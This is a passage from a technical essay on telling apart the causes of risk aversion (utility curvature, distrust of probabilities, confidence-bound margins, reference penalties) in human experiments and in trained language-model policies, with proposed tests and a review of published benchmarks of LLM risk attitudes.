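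This is good evidence against smooth curvature for some individuals but doesn't establish how common kinks are. The share of 56 out of 80 depends on the formula for $u$. When Choi and colleagues used an exponential curve instead of a power curve, the median $a$ fell to 1, which means no kink. Their method also required $a$ to be at least 1, so random errors could create a kink but not its opposite. One participant followed logarithmic utility almost exactly but was assigned a large kink because of a few unusual choices. However, the researchers found that their method missed visible kinks more often than it found false ones. Some people may also have chosen an equal division because it is an easy rule to follow.

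*A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) describes an experiment that assumes no formula for utility, and its results reject both linear and concave utility functions. According to the paper, a standard laboratory task makes most people look risk-averse only because researchers assume a particular family of curves when they interpret the answers.

### The calibration argument

People often turn down small gambles with a positive average payoff. Bengt Hansson (1988) and Matthew Rabin (2000) made the calibration argument that the diminishing value of wealth can't explain this, because a utility curve that bends enough to matter over a few dollars would flatten almost completely over a few hundred.

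Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, restate Hansson's example. Suppose that a person, however rich or poor, is indifferent between a sure gain of \$1 and an even chance of \$3 or nothing. The utility function $u(x) = 1 - c^x$ fits these choices if

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c^3),$$

which gives $c \approx 0.618$. Each extra dollar then adds only 0.618 times as much utility as the one before, and after \$20 a further dollar adds less than a ten-thousandth as much as the first. Starting from nothing, a gain of \$1 adds 0.382 to the person's utility, while no gain, however large, can add more than 1. The person must therefore prefer a sure \$1 to a 25 per cent chance of \$1 million. Since almost nobody would make that choice, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

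One assumption is that utility depends on total wealth. Harrison and colleagues point out that the axioms of expected utility theory don't require this, and that the economist William Vickrey applied utility to income instead in 1945. If people judge each gamble by its gains and losses, their utility can curve over a few dollars without flattening as they get richer. Later work extended the argument to many other theories in which utility depends on total wealth, so dropping expected utility alone isn't enough to avoid it.

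Another assumption is that people turn down the same small gambles across a wide range of wealth. Experiments had usually compared people with different amounts of money, who may also have different utility functions. Harrison and colleagues instead tested the assumption with a design by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj that varies each person's wealth within the experiment while keeping the possible gain and loss fixed.

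They gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average. In one choice, students could keep \$15 or take an even chance of \$7 or \$25. In another, they could keep \$135 or take an even chance of \$127 or \$145. Both gambles risk \$8 to gain \$10. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell steadily as the sure amount rose:

| Sure amount | Probability of the safe choice (%) |
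|---:|---:|
| \$15 | 68 |
| \$30 | 56 |
| \$120 | 38 |
| \$135 | 33 |

Harrison and colleagues conclude that the students were not averse to small gambles over a wide enough range of wealth for the calibration argument to apply. They make no claim about other populations.

The result undermines one assumption of the calibration argument, but it also casts doubt on the assumption about total wealth, which the test relies on. A difference of \$120 is small compared with most people's total wealth, especially if that includes future earnings. It would be strange for a curve over total wealth to make someone cautious at one point and willing to gamble at another just \$120 higher. The students may instead have compared the possible loss with the amount on the screen, since losing \$8 seems much worse when the alternative is \$15 than when it is \$135. The experiment is therefore good evidence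 that caution depends on the sure amount on offer, but not that a single curve over total wealth explains this dependence.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a choice between two bets that offer the same prize, where people know the odds of only one. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins the prize if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour.

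Suppose someone prefers to bet on the known urn whether they are betting on red or black. If they maximise expected utility, they must think that red and black each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 1. No utility curve can explain these preferences, because all the bets have the same two possible outcomes, so only the chance of winning can make one bet better than another.

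This comparison can separate exponential utility from multiplier preferences, which come from distrust of the probabilities. The two lead to the same choices when every probability could be wrong, but to different choices when there is a second source of uncertainty whose odds the person trusts.

Suppose that one person has each kind of preference, and that both think red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn. With a prize of 2 points and $\beta = 1$ in the entropic formula, the known bet has the same values as the fair coin flip described earlier:

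| Cause of caution | Sure value of the known bet | Sure value of the unknown bet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exponential utility | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Distrust of the unknown odds | 1.00 | 0.57 |

An observer needs to see a bet on the known urn to tell these people apart. One such bet is enough, because distrust has no effect when the odds are known, while curvature has the same effect in both urns.

The comparison can also measure the two causes in one person. If someone values the known bet at a sure 0.8 points and the unknown bet at a sure 0.5, curvature explains 0.2 points of the premium and the unknown odds explain 0.3. This assumes that the person values prizes the same way whether or not the odds are known. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) points out that several leading models of aversion to unknown odds depend on that assumption.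 The person must also be free to choose the winning colour. Otherwise they might avoid the unknown urn because they suspect it contains few balls of that colour, rather than because they dislike unknown odds.

### Refusing free information

Another test offers a person free information before they choose. Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse it if the information can't affect anything except their choice. The philosopher I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Let $e$ be what the person might learn and $A$ the option they choose. Then

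$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_A \mathbb{E}[u(A) \mid e]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_A \mathbb{E}[u(A)].$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning $e$ and then taking the best option, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. Anyone who has learned $e$ can still take the option they would have chosen without it, so learning can't lower their expected utility. The proof works for a utility function of any shape, so even extreme curvature gives no reason to refuse to learn $e$.

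Some theories allow a dislike of risk that isn't part of the utility function. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, improvements count for less, and an even chance of \$10 or nothing is worth only \$2.50 to someone who values every dollar equally.

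Campbell-Moore and Salow show how such a person can prefer not to know. Suppose that the person holds one of 100 numbered tickets and doesn't know which. The safe option pays \$1,000 whatever the number. The risky option pays nothing for ticket 1, \$2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and \$1,000 for the rest. With $r(p) = p^2$ and a straight utility function, the risky option is worth

$$0.99^2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.10^2 \times 1{,}000 = 990.10$$

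dollars, so the person takes the safe one. But if they learn that their ticket is between 1 and 11, the risky option offers \$2,000 with a probability of 10 in 11. It is then worth about \$1,653, and they switch to it. If they learn that their ticket is between 12 and 100, both options pay \$1,000. Finding out before choosing therefore leads to the same payments as taking the risky option from the start. The person prefers the safe option to that, and would pay up to \$9.90 to avoid finding out.

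A person with a curved utility function can also prefer the safe option without wanting to avoid the information. Suppose the utilities of nothing, \$1,000 and \$2,000 are 0, 1 and 1.05. The safe option then has a utility of 1 and the risky one has an expected utility of 0.995. After learning that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the person still prefers the safe option, because the expected utility of the risky one is now about 0.955. The information doesn't change the person's choice, so they have no reason to refuse it.

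Refusing information is strong evidence against expected utility only if the person has no other reason to refuse, such as finding the information tedious, expecting to misinterpret it or thinking it irrelevant. Accepting information is much weaker evidence for expected utility, because risk-avoidant people refuse only when the information would lead them to choose something they now regard as worse. Even then, they have no reason to refuse if they can commit in advance to the safe option.

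The test also can't separate exponential utility from distrust of every probability. If the strength of the distrust stays the same as evidence arrives, the two rank all options alike before and after it arrives, so neither gives a reason to refuse evidence. To tell them apart, a researcher still needs a source of uncertainty whose odds the subject trusts.

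## Tests that would separate the causes in a trained policy

Economists separated the causes of human caution by changing one thing at a time, such as a person's wealth or what they knew about the odds. Experimenters can do the same with a trained policy, and they have more control over it than over a person. They can read its training objective, change the reference penalty or the uncertainty estimates, and retrain it from the same starting point.

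The tests need outputs for which the experimenter knows the average reward and the spread of rewards. A small artificial task can supply them, with a few possible outputs for each prompt and rewards that the experimenter sets. A sensible first step is to train four policies on this task, each with only one cause of caution, and check that the tests identify the right cause. If the tests fail here, they will reveal little about a language model whose training is unknown.

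### What each cause predicts

The table shows how each change would affect the preference for the steady response. The explicit margin is a lower confidence bound that accounts for ignorance about the reward. The curvature is an exponential curve averaged over the plausible rewards. All the predictions are calculations from the formulas. The last column shows whether a published experiment on language models comes close to the test.

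| Change | Belief correction | Explicit margin | Curvature | Reference penalty | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the spread, keep the posterior mean | no effect | stronger | stronger | no effect | none known |
| Replace ignorance with known chance | disappears | disappears | remains | no effect | none known |
| Shrink the spread, keep the posterior mean | no premium | premium falls in proportion to the spread | premium falls with the spread squared | no premium | in part |
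| Divide all means and spreads by ten | disappears if the prior stays the same | remains | disappears | depends on $\beta$ | in part |
| Bundle independent risks | no effect | weaker if the margin covers the bundle | no effect | no effect | none known |
| Shuffle the uncertainty estimates | changes | changes | changes | no effect | in part |
| Lower $\beta$ | stronger | stronger | stronger | disappears | in part |
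| Add only upside to the uncertain response | weaker | can be stronger | weaker | weaker | none known |

### Changing the spread but not the mean

With an ensemble, the experimenter can run this test by replacing each model's score $R_i$ for a response with $m + c(R_i - m)$, where $m$ is the average score for that response. This multiplies the spread by $c$ without changing the average. The experimenter then trains a new policy on the altered scores and keeps everything else the same.

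In the earlier comparison, each of the four causes led a policy to give the uncertain response 46 per cent of the time. If the experimenter halves the spread of that response's reward posterior and keeps the mean fixed, the share rises to 53 per cent under the confidence bound and 55 per cent under the exponential curve. It stays at 46 per cent under belief correction and the reference penalty.

The experimenter has to hold the posterior mean fixed rather than the raw score. In the belief-correction case, the raw score was 1.3 and the posterior mean was 0.80. Halving the noise while leaving the raw score at 1.3 raises the posterior mean to 1.12 and the share to 54 per cent, and this rise in the share looks just like a response to risk. To keep the mean at 0.80, the experimenter must lower the raw score to 0.93.

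### Known chance in place of ignorance

Suppose the uncertain response leads to a reward of 0.3 or 2.3 equally often, and thousands of trials have confirmed this. Its average is still 1.3 and its standard deviation 1.0, but the average is now known. A margin for ignorance drops to zero and belief correction has no noise left to remove, so a system with either would now choose the uncertain response. A system using the exponential curve would still choose the steady response, which has a certainty equivalent of 0.98, against 0.87 for the uncertain one.

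This test corresponds to the two urns in the human experiments, and it depends on two details of the training. A curve responds to chance only if the developer applies it to each outcome rather than to the reward model's estimate of their average, because averaging removes the chance. A margin can also remain after the change if the developer calculated it from all the variation in the data, including disagreement between raters.

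### The slope of the premium

An experimenter can measure a policy's risk premium by having it choose between a response with an uncertain reward and responses with known rewards. The premium is the posterior mean of the uncertain reward minus the known reward at which the policy is indifferent. The experimenter can repeat this at several posterior standard deviations, keeping the mean fixed, and plot the premium against the standard deviation on log-log axes. The slope is 1 for a confidence bound and 2 for a variance penalty. It is also 2 for an exponential utility if the posterior is normal.

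Belief correction can pass for curvature if the experimenter measures the premium from the raw score. With a prior variance of 1 and a raw score of 1.3, the gap between the raw score and the posterior mean is

$$1.3 \times \frac{e^2}{1 + e^2},$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For small $e$ this also has a slope of 2. Low-scoring outputs reveal the difference, because belief correction raises a score that is below the prior mean, whereas curvature always lowers an uncertain response's certainty equivalent.

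A corner in the utility function also gives a slope of 1, but only near the corner, so an experimenter should repeat the test at several reward levels. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) derives such a corner from an aversion to all even bets around a reference point.

The same paper discusses the probability premium, the increase over even odds needed for an agent to accept a bet. It has no units, which is useful when the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Under the exponential curve, the premium is 23 percentage points for a bet that wins or loses 1 point, but only 2.5 percentage points for a bet of 0.1 points. Under a confidence bound with $k = 1$, it is 35 percentage points for a bet of any size.

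### The rescaling test

A simpler version needs only the two standard responses. Divide all means and spreads by ten and leave the decision rules unchanged. The steady response now has an average of 0.10 and a spread of 0.02, and the uncertain one an average of 0.13 and a spread of 0.10:

| Rule | Steady, original | Uncertain, original | Steady, divided by ten | Uncertain, divided by ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
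| Confidence bound, $k = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Exponential utility (certainty equivalent) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.0998 | 0.125 |

When the rewards are divided by more than 1.6, the exponential utility switches from the steady response to the uncertain one, because its risk premium shrinks faster than the rewards. The confidence bound still chooses the steady response. The rewards must become smaller in the same units for this switch to happen. If the old rewards are only rewritten in units ten times larger, the curvature coefficient has to increase tenfold to describe the same preferences, and the choice stays the same.

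Belief correction also switches its preferred response if its prior stays the same. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the raw scores are 1.0 for the steady response and 1.3 for the other. Their posterior means are 0.96 and 0.65 before the rescaling, and 0.100 and 0.129 afterwards. If the developer rescales the prior too, the steady response stays ahead.

For a policy with a reference penalty, the experimenter should divide $\beta$ by ten as well. Otherwise the rewards become too small to outweigh the penalty and the policy falls back on its reference. The next table gives the share of the uncertain response in per cent. The reference policy gives both responses equally often, except in the last row, where it gives the uncertain one 38 per cent of the time:

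| Cause | Original, $\beta = 1$ | Divided by ten, $\beta = 1$ | Divided by ten, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence bound, $k = 1$ | 38 | 49 | 38 |
| Exponential utility | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Belief correction, prior unchanged | 42 | 51 | 57 |
| Reference penalty alone | 46 | 39 | 46 |

The confidence bound and the exponential curve differ by only 2 percentage points with $\beta$ left at 1, and noise in a training run could easily hide a difference that small. The difference grows to 18 points when $\beta = 0.1$.

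The rescaling test doesn't rule out every smooth utility curve. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of 5 or 15 is worth a sure 8.66, and an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 is worth a sure 0.866. The premium is 13 per cent of the average in both cases, so rescaling doesn't change the choice, just as it doesn't under a confidence bound. Shrinking the spread while keeping the average at 10 does separate the two. If the possible deviation falls from 5 to 0.5, the logarithmic premium falls about a hundredfold, from 1.34 to 0.0125, while the bound's deduction falls only tenfold.

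### Bundles of independent risks

Bundling answers helps a confidence bound only if their errors are independent. In the earlier example of 100 answers, each with a spread of 1, bundling cut the deduction from 1 point per answer to 0.1. With the same independent errors, the exponential curve deducts 0.5 points per answer whether it is applied to each answer or to the total.

If one flaw causes all 100 errors, the curve still subtracts 0.5 points per answer when it applies to each answer separately, but 50 points per answer when it applies to the total. An experimenter can therefore compare independent errors with shared ones to find out whether the system judges outputs one by one or together, and which kind of rule it follows.

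### Shuffled uncertainty estimates

A deduction for uncertainty may help for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. It makes rewards smaller, changes how much influence each prompt has, and may slow training. An experimenter can check for this by shuffling the uncertainty estimates among responses. If the deduction helps just as much with shuffled estimates, the benefit doesn't come from knowing which responses are uncertain.

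In the two-response example, swapping the spreads gives the originally steady response a lower confidence bound of 0 and the originally uncertain one a bound of 1.1. The exponential curve gives them values of 0.5 and 1.28. Both rules therefore switch to the originally uncertain response, which averages 1.3, while a policy that was cautious only because of its reference penalty does not change.

The estimates should be shuffled only among responses to the same prompt, because moving them between prompts also changes which prompts carry the largest deductions, and that can affect training by itself. A stricter control shuffles only among responses to the same prompt that have similar length and format. If results are no worse under this control, the estimates were useful mainly as a measure of length or format.

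*From Curiosity to Caution* reports the closest published control, a comparison with a random network's features. At the best weight for each, the penalty for unfamiliar answers raised final accuracy on school mathematics by 9.8 points with the reward model's features and by 3.7 points with random ones. The penalty therefore achieved more than a third of the improvement without the reward model's features. But random features still carry some information about which answers are unusual, so a true shuffle might have helped less. The variance-weighted method of Banerjee and colleagues still needs a test of this kind.

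### Changing the reference penalty

Under a reference penalty, the odds of two responses follow

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{f(y_1) - f(y_2)}{\beta},$$

where $f$ is whatever score the system optimises, after any deduction or correction. Plotting the left side against $1/\beta$ gives a straight line. Its slope is the difference in scores, and its starting point is the preference of the reference policy.

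Lowering $\beta$ is the clearest test of whether a policy's caution comes from its reference policy or from a confidence bound. Suppose two policies both give the uncertain response 46 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$. The first is cautious only because its reference policy favours the steady response, and the second has a confidence bound with $k = 0.6$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the uncertain response's share to 93 per cent in the first policy and cuts it to 14 per cent in the second.

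Changing the reference policy has limited value as a test, because the formula multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the cause, so every policy will follow its reference to some extent. The useful measurement is the preference that remains when the reference gives both responses equally often. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, making the reference policy more uneven raised the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 19 to 41 per cent under a KL limit, even though the rewards and their noise stayed the same.

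The test assumes that $\beta$ affects only the reference penalty, but Hahami and colleagues also use it to set the strength of the pessimism. For the two responses and an even reference, the log odds of the uncertain response are then $0.3/\beta - 0.48/\beta^2$. Plotted against $1/\beta$, this curves downwards instead of following a straight line. The curve would show that the two share a coefficient, but an experimenter who tried only two values of $\beta$ would miss it.

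### Rules that agree in most tests

Normally distributed beliefs can't distinguish a variance penalty from exponential utility, so the experimenter needs skewed ones. Reflecting an ensemble's scores around their mean $m$, by replacing each $R_i$ with $2m - R_i$, can provide them. This preserves the mean and the spread but reverses the skew. In the earlier ensemble, eight models gave a score of 2 and two gave −1. After reflection, eight give 0.8 and two give 3.8. The variance-penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.68 both times, while the exponential certainty equivalent rises from 0.43 to 1.01.

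A second test adds only upside, which spread-based rules tend to penalise. Suppose a response has a known reward, and the experimenter adds a 10 per cent chance of one extra point. The confidence bound with $k = 1$ falls by 0.2, while the variance-penalised score rises by 0.06 and the exponential certainty equivalent by 0.07. If the chance is of ten extra points instead, the variance-penalised score also falls, by 3.5, but the certainty equivalent still rises, so these two cases are enough to tell the three rules apart.

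Exponential utility and a worst case over beliefs lead to the same choices unless the system faces a source of chance that it trusts. A confidence bound leads to the same choices as a belief that rewards fall short of their estimates by $k$ spreads, so an observer who sees only choices can't tell whether the system dislikes uncertainty or expects uncertain responses to be worse than estimated. Knowing the system's beliefs would distinguish the two, and comparing estimates with true rewards would show whether such a belief was justified.

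### Measurements of risk attitudes in language models

Most published measurements use gambles with stated odds, so they can't detect a discount for uncertainty about the reward itself. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a set of choices in which each option lists outcomes and their probabilities. Experimenters could use this format for gambles with skewed outcomes, which can distinguish a variance penalty from a curved utility function.

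One experiment comes close to the rescaling test. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average. The average rose in steps from \$10 to \$10 million. At each step, they offered 41 sure amounts, 50 times each, to find where the model switched between the gamble and the sure amount.

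A confidence bound and logarithmic utility both predict that the percentage premium stays constant from step to step, while exponential utility predicts a sudden rise. Forethought gives the example of a system with $\alpha = 0.000001$, which is almost neutral about gambles of \$1,000 but extremely cautious when the stakes are astronomical. In this experiment, its premium would be about 1 per cent at \$100,000, 12 per cent at \$1 million and 43 per cent at \$10 million.

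The results fit neither pattern well. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 per cent of neutrality throughout, as a system that maximises expected value would. The premium rose gradually from about 5 to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may reproduce human behaviour from their training data, since people also become more cautious as stakes rise.

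A second experiment varied the average and the spread separately, which gives a rough slope test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first sure amount below the average on every gamble, so any premium was too small to measure. The most cautious model, GLM-5.2, had a premium of roughly 0.3 spreads when the average was \$4, whether the spread was 60 cents or \$4. With an average of \$200, the premium was between 0.6 and 0.7 spreads, again with little effect from the size of the spread. (These figures assume that the sure amounts ran from the gamble's lower payoff to its higher one.)

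For a smooth curve, the premium divided by the spread should grow as the spread grows. GLM-5.2 behaved more like a system with a confidence bound whose multiplier increases with the stakes. This is weak evidence for such a rule, because the model would produce the same numbers if it simply always accepted a sure amount a fixed fraction of the way from the lower payoff to the average.

Other results show that an observer can easily mistake something else for risk aversion. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Claude Opus 5 chose the sure 14, although the gamble averages 45. It wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that was the reason, the choice isn't evidence about its attitude to risk, because it wasn't trying to increase the number of decisions. Mikaelson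 and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate risk attitudes from the value of the goods on offer.

Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent also depended on who would receive the tokens. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, it was 9.1 tokens when the model chose for itself and 8.0 when it chose for a person. The gamble's average and spread were the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option did, so leaving out refusals could distort an estimated premium.

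A model can also choose cautiously because it overestimates the danger. To address this, Sun, Min and colleagues had six language models and 100 people rate the risk of each situation before choosing an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive (*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, 2026). The tasks were steering a drone, assigning priority to patients and dividing an investment.

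At a given level of perceived risk, five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4, the sixth, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks, so the perfect agreement depends on excluding it after seeing the results. The strength of each model's reaction to an increase in perceived risk was much less consistent between tasks.

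This design separates a misjudged risk from a cautious response to it, which improves on asking for choices alone. But it doesn't hold the average outcome fixed. A drone is more likely to crash in a strong wind, so even a system that simply maximises expected reward should choose a safer route as the danger grows. The fitted curves therefore mix risk attitude with the effect of maximising expected reward, and they can't show whether a margin or diminishing returns causes the caution.

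### Testing the rule and testing the finished policy

During optimisation, an experimenter can change the ensemble's spread on a response and see the response's score change at once, but a trained policy doesn't take the spread as an input. Suppose an ensemble disagreed about answers that cite obscure sources, and the margin subtracted for disagreement lowered their scores until the policy stopped writing them. If developers later collect enough comparisons to settle the disagreement, the scores will recover, but the policy will keep avoiding these answers until they retrain it.

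The policy may have learned only to avoid unfamiliar answers, not uncertain rewards. To find out, an experimenter needs some answers that look unusual but have rewards that everyone agrees are high, such as a strange proof that a computer has verified, and others that look ordinary but get conflicting scores from the reward models. A policy that avoids the strange proof and gives the answer with conflicting scores has learned to favour familiar answers. The opposite pattern would suggest that it distinguishes uncertainty from unfamiliarity, provided that it hadn't seen similar answers in training.

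Tests of the training process avoid this problem but require more compute. The experimenter trains several policies from the same starting point, some with the real spreads, some with halved spreads and some with shuffled spreads. Each version needs several runs, because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effect. Comparing the versions shows how the uncertainty estimates affected the policy, whether or not the policy itself represents uncertainty.

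### Confounds

Errors in estimating the spread can change the fitted slope. Suppose the premium is proportional to the square of the spread, and the experimenter uses responses with spreads of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the experimenter estimates those spreads from five reward models with normally distributed scores, the estimation errors reduce the fitted slope from 2 to about 1.3, closer to what a confidence bound predicts. Using an artificial task in which the experimenter sets the spreads avoids this problem.

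The unit of uncertainty also matters. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes its rule as a lower confidence bound, but the rule subtracts a squared prediction error. If the prediction error were proportional to the spread, the deduction would grow with the square of the spread (a slope of 2), like a variance penalty. For calibration, Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping raters' stated confidence, because the usual training data record a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same choice and so lose information about uncertainty that a reward model could learn from.

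Reward normalisation can undo the rescaling that the test relies on. Many training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the reduction in reward size, so a curve applied afterwards will not produce a switch. *From Curiosity to Caution* normalises both the scores and the uncertainty estimates. An experimenter has to turn normalisation off or fix the divisor before changing the rewards.

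Limited exploration can also look like caution. If the reference policy gives the uncertain response once in a thousand attempts and training draws 16 responses to each prompt, only 1.6 per cent of these sets of 16 will contain it. The trained policy may then produce the response rarely because training seldom had a chance to reward it. Placing the response among the candidates by hand removes this cause, and so does calculating the best policy exactly for a short list, as Banerjee and colleagues did with 16 candidates.

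Length and style are harder to remove, because reward models often disagree about answers that are long or oddly formatted. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives an example in which the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Both changes are improvements, but a penalty for long or badly formatted answers could have made them without measuring uncertainty. Matching answers by length and format before comparing their spreads would help to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length and style.

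### What "deliberate" caution can mean

Caution can be deliberate in the sense that developers wrote it into the objective, which is the easiest sense to check because the coefficient appears in the training code. The coefficient shows what the developers intended, but it doesn't establish that the trained policy takes uncertainty into account. For example, a policy trained with a margin may have learned only to avoid obscure citations.

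A model can also be deliberately cautious, representing uncertainty and using it to choose. Written reasoning offers some evidence for this. When Claude Opus 5 turned down a riskier pension fund with a higher average return, it cited diminishing returns, writing that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that most models had written out an expected value in at least 93 per cent of the choices that departed from it, so those departures were rarely arithmetic errors. They warn that such explanations may not reflect the real reasons for a choice.

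In the weakest sense, a policy is cautious only in an observer's description of it. Anyone can calculate a risk premium from a policy's choices, even if the policy only stayed close to a reference that happened to favour steady responses. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, most of the instability in the model's choices depended on whether the prompt included a sentence telling it to maximise a particular quantity, so the apparent risk attitude may have been uncertainty about the goal.

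Evidence for the stronger sense of representation would have to come from inside the model. Researchers could look for a pattern of internal activity that predicts the spread of a response's reward after controlling for length, format and familiarity. Finding one would show that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers could change this uncertainty signal while keeping the prompt and candidate responses fixed. If lowering the signal makes the model choose the uncertain response and raising it has the opposite effect, the model is using its own estimate of uncertainty.
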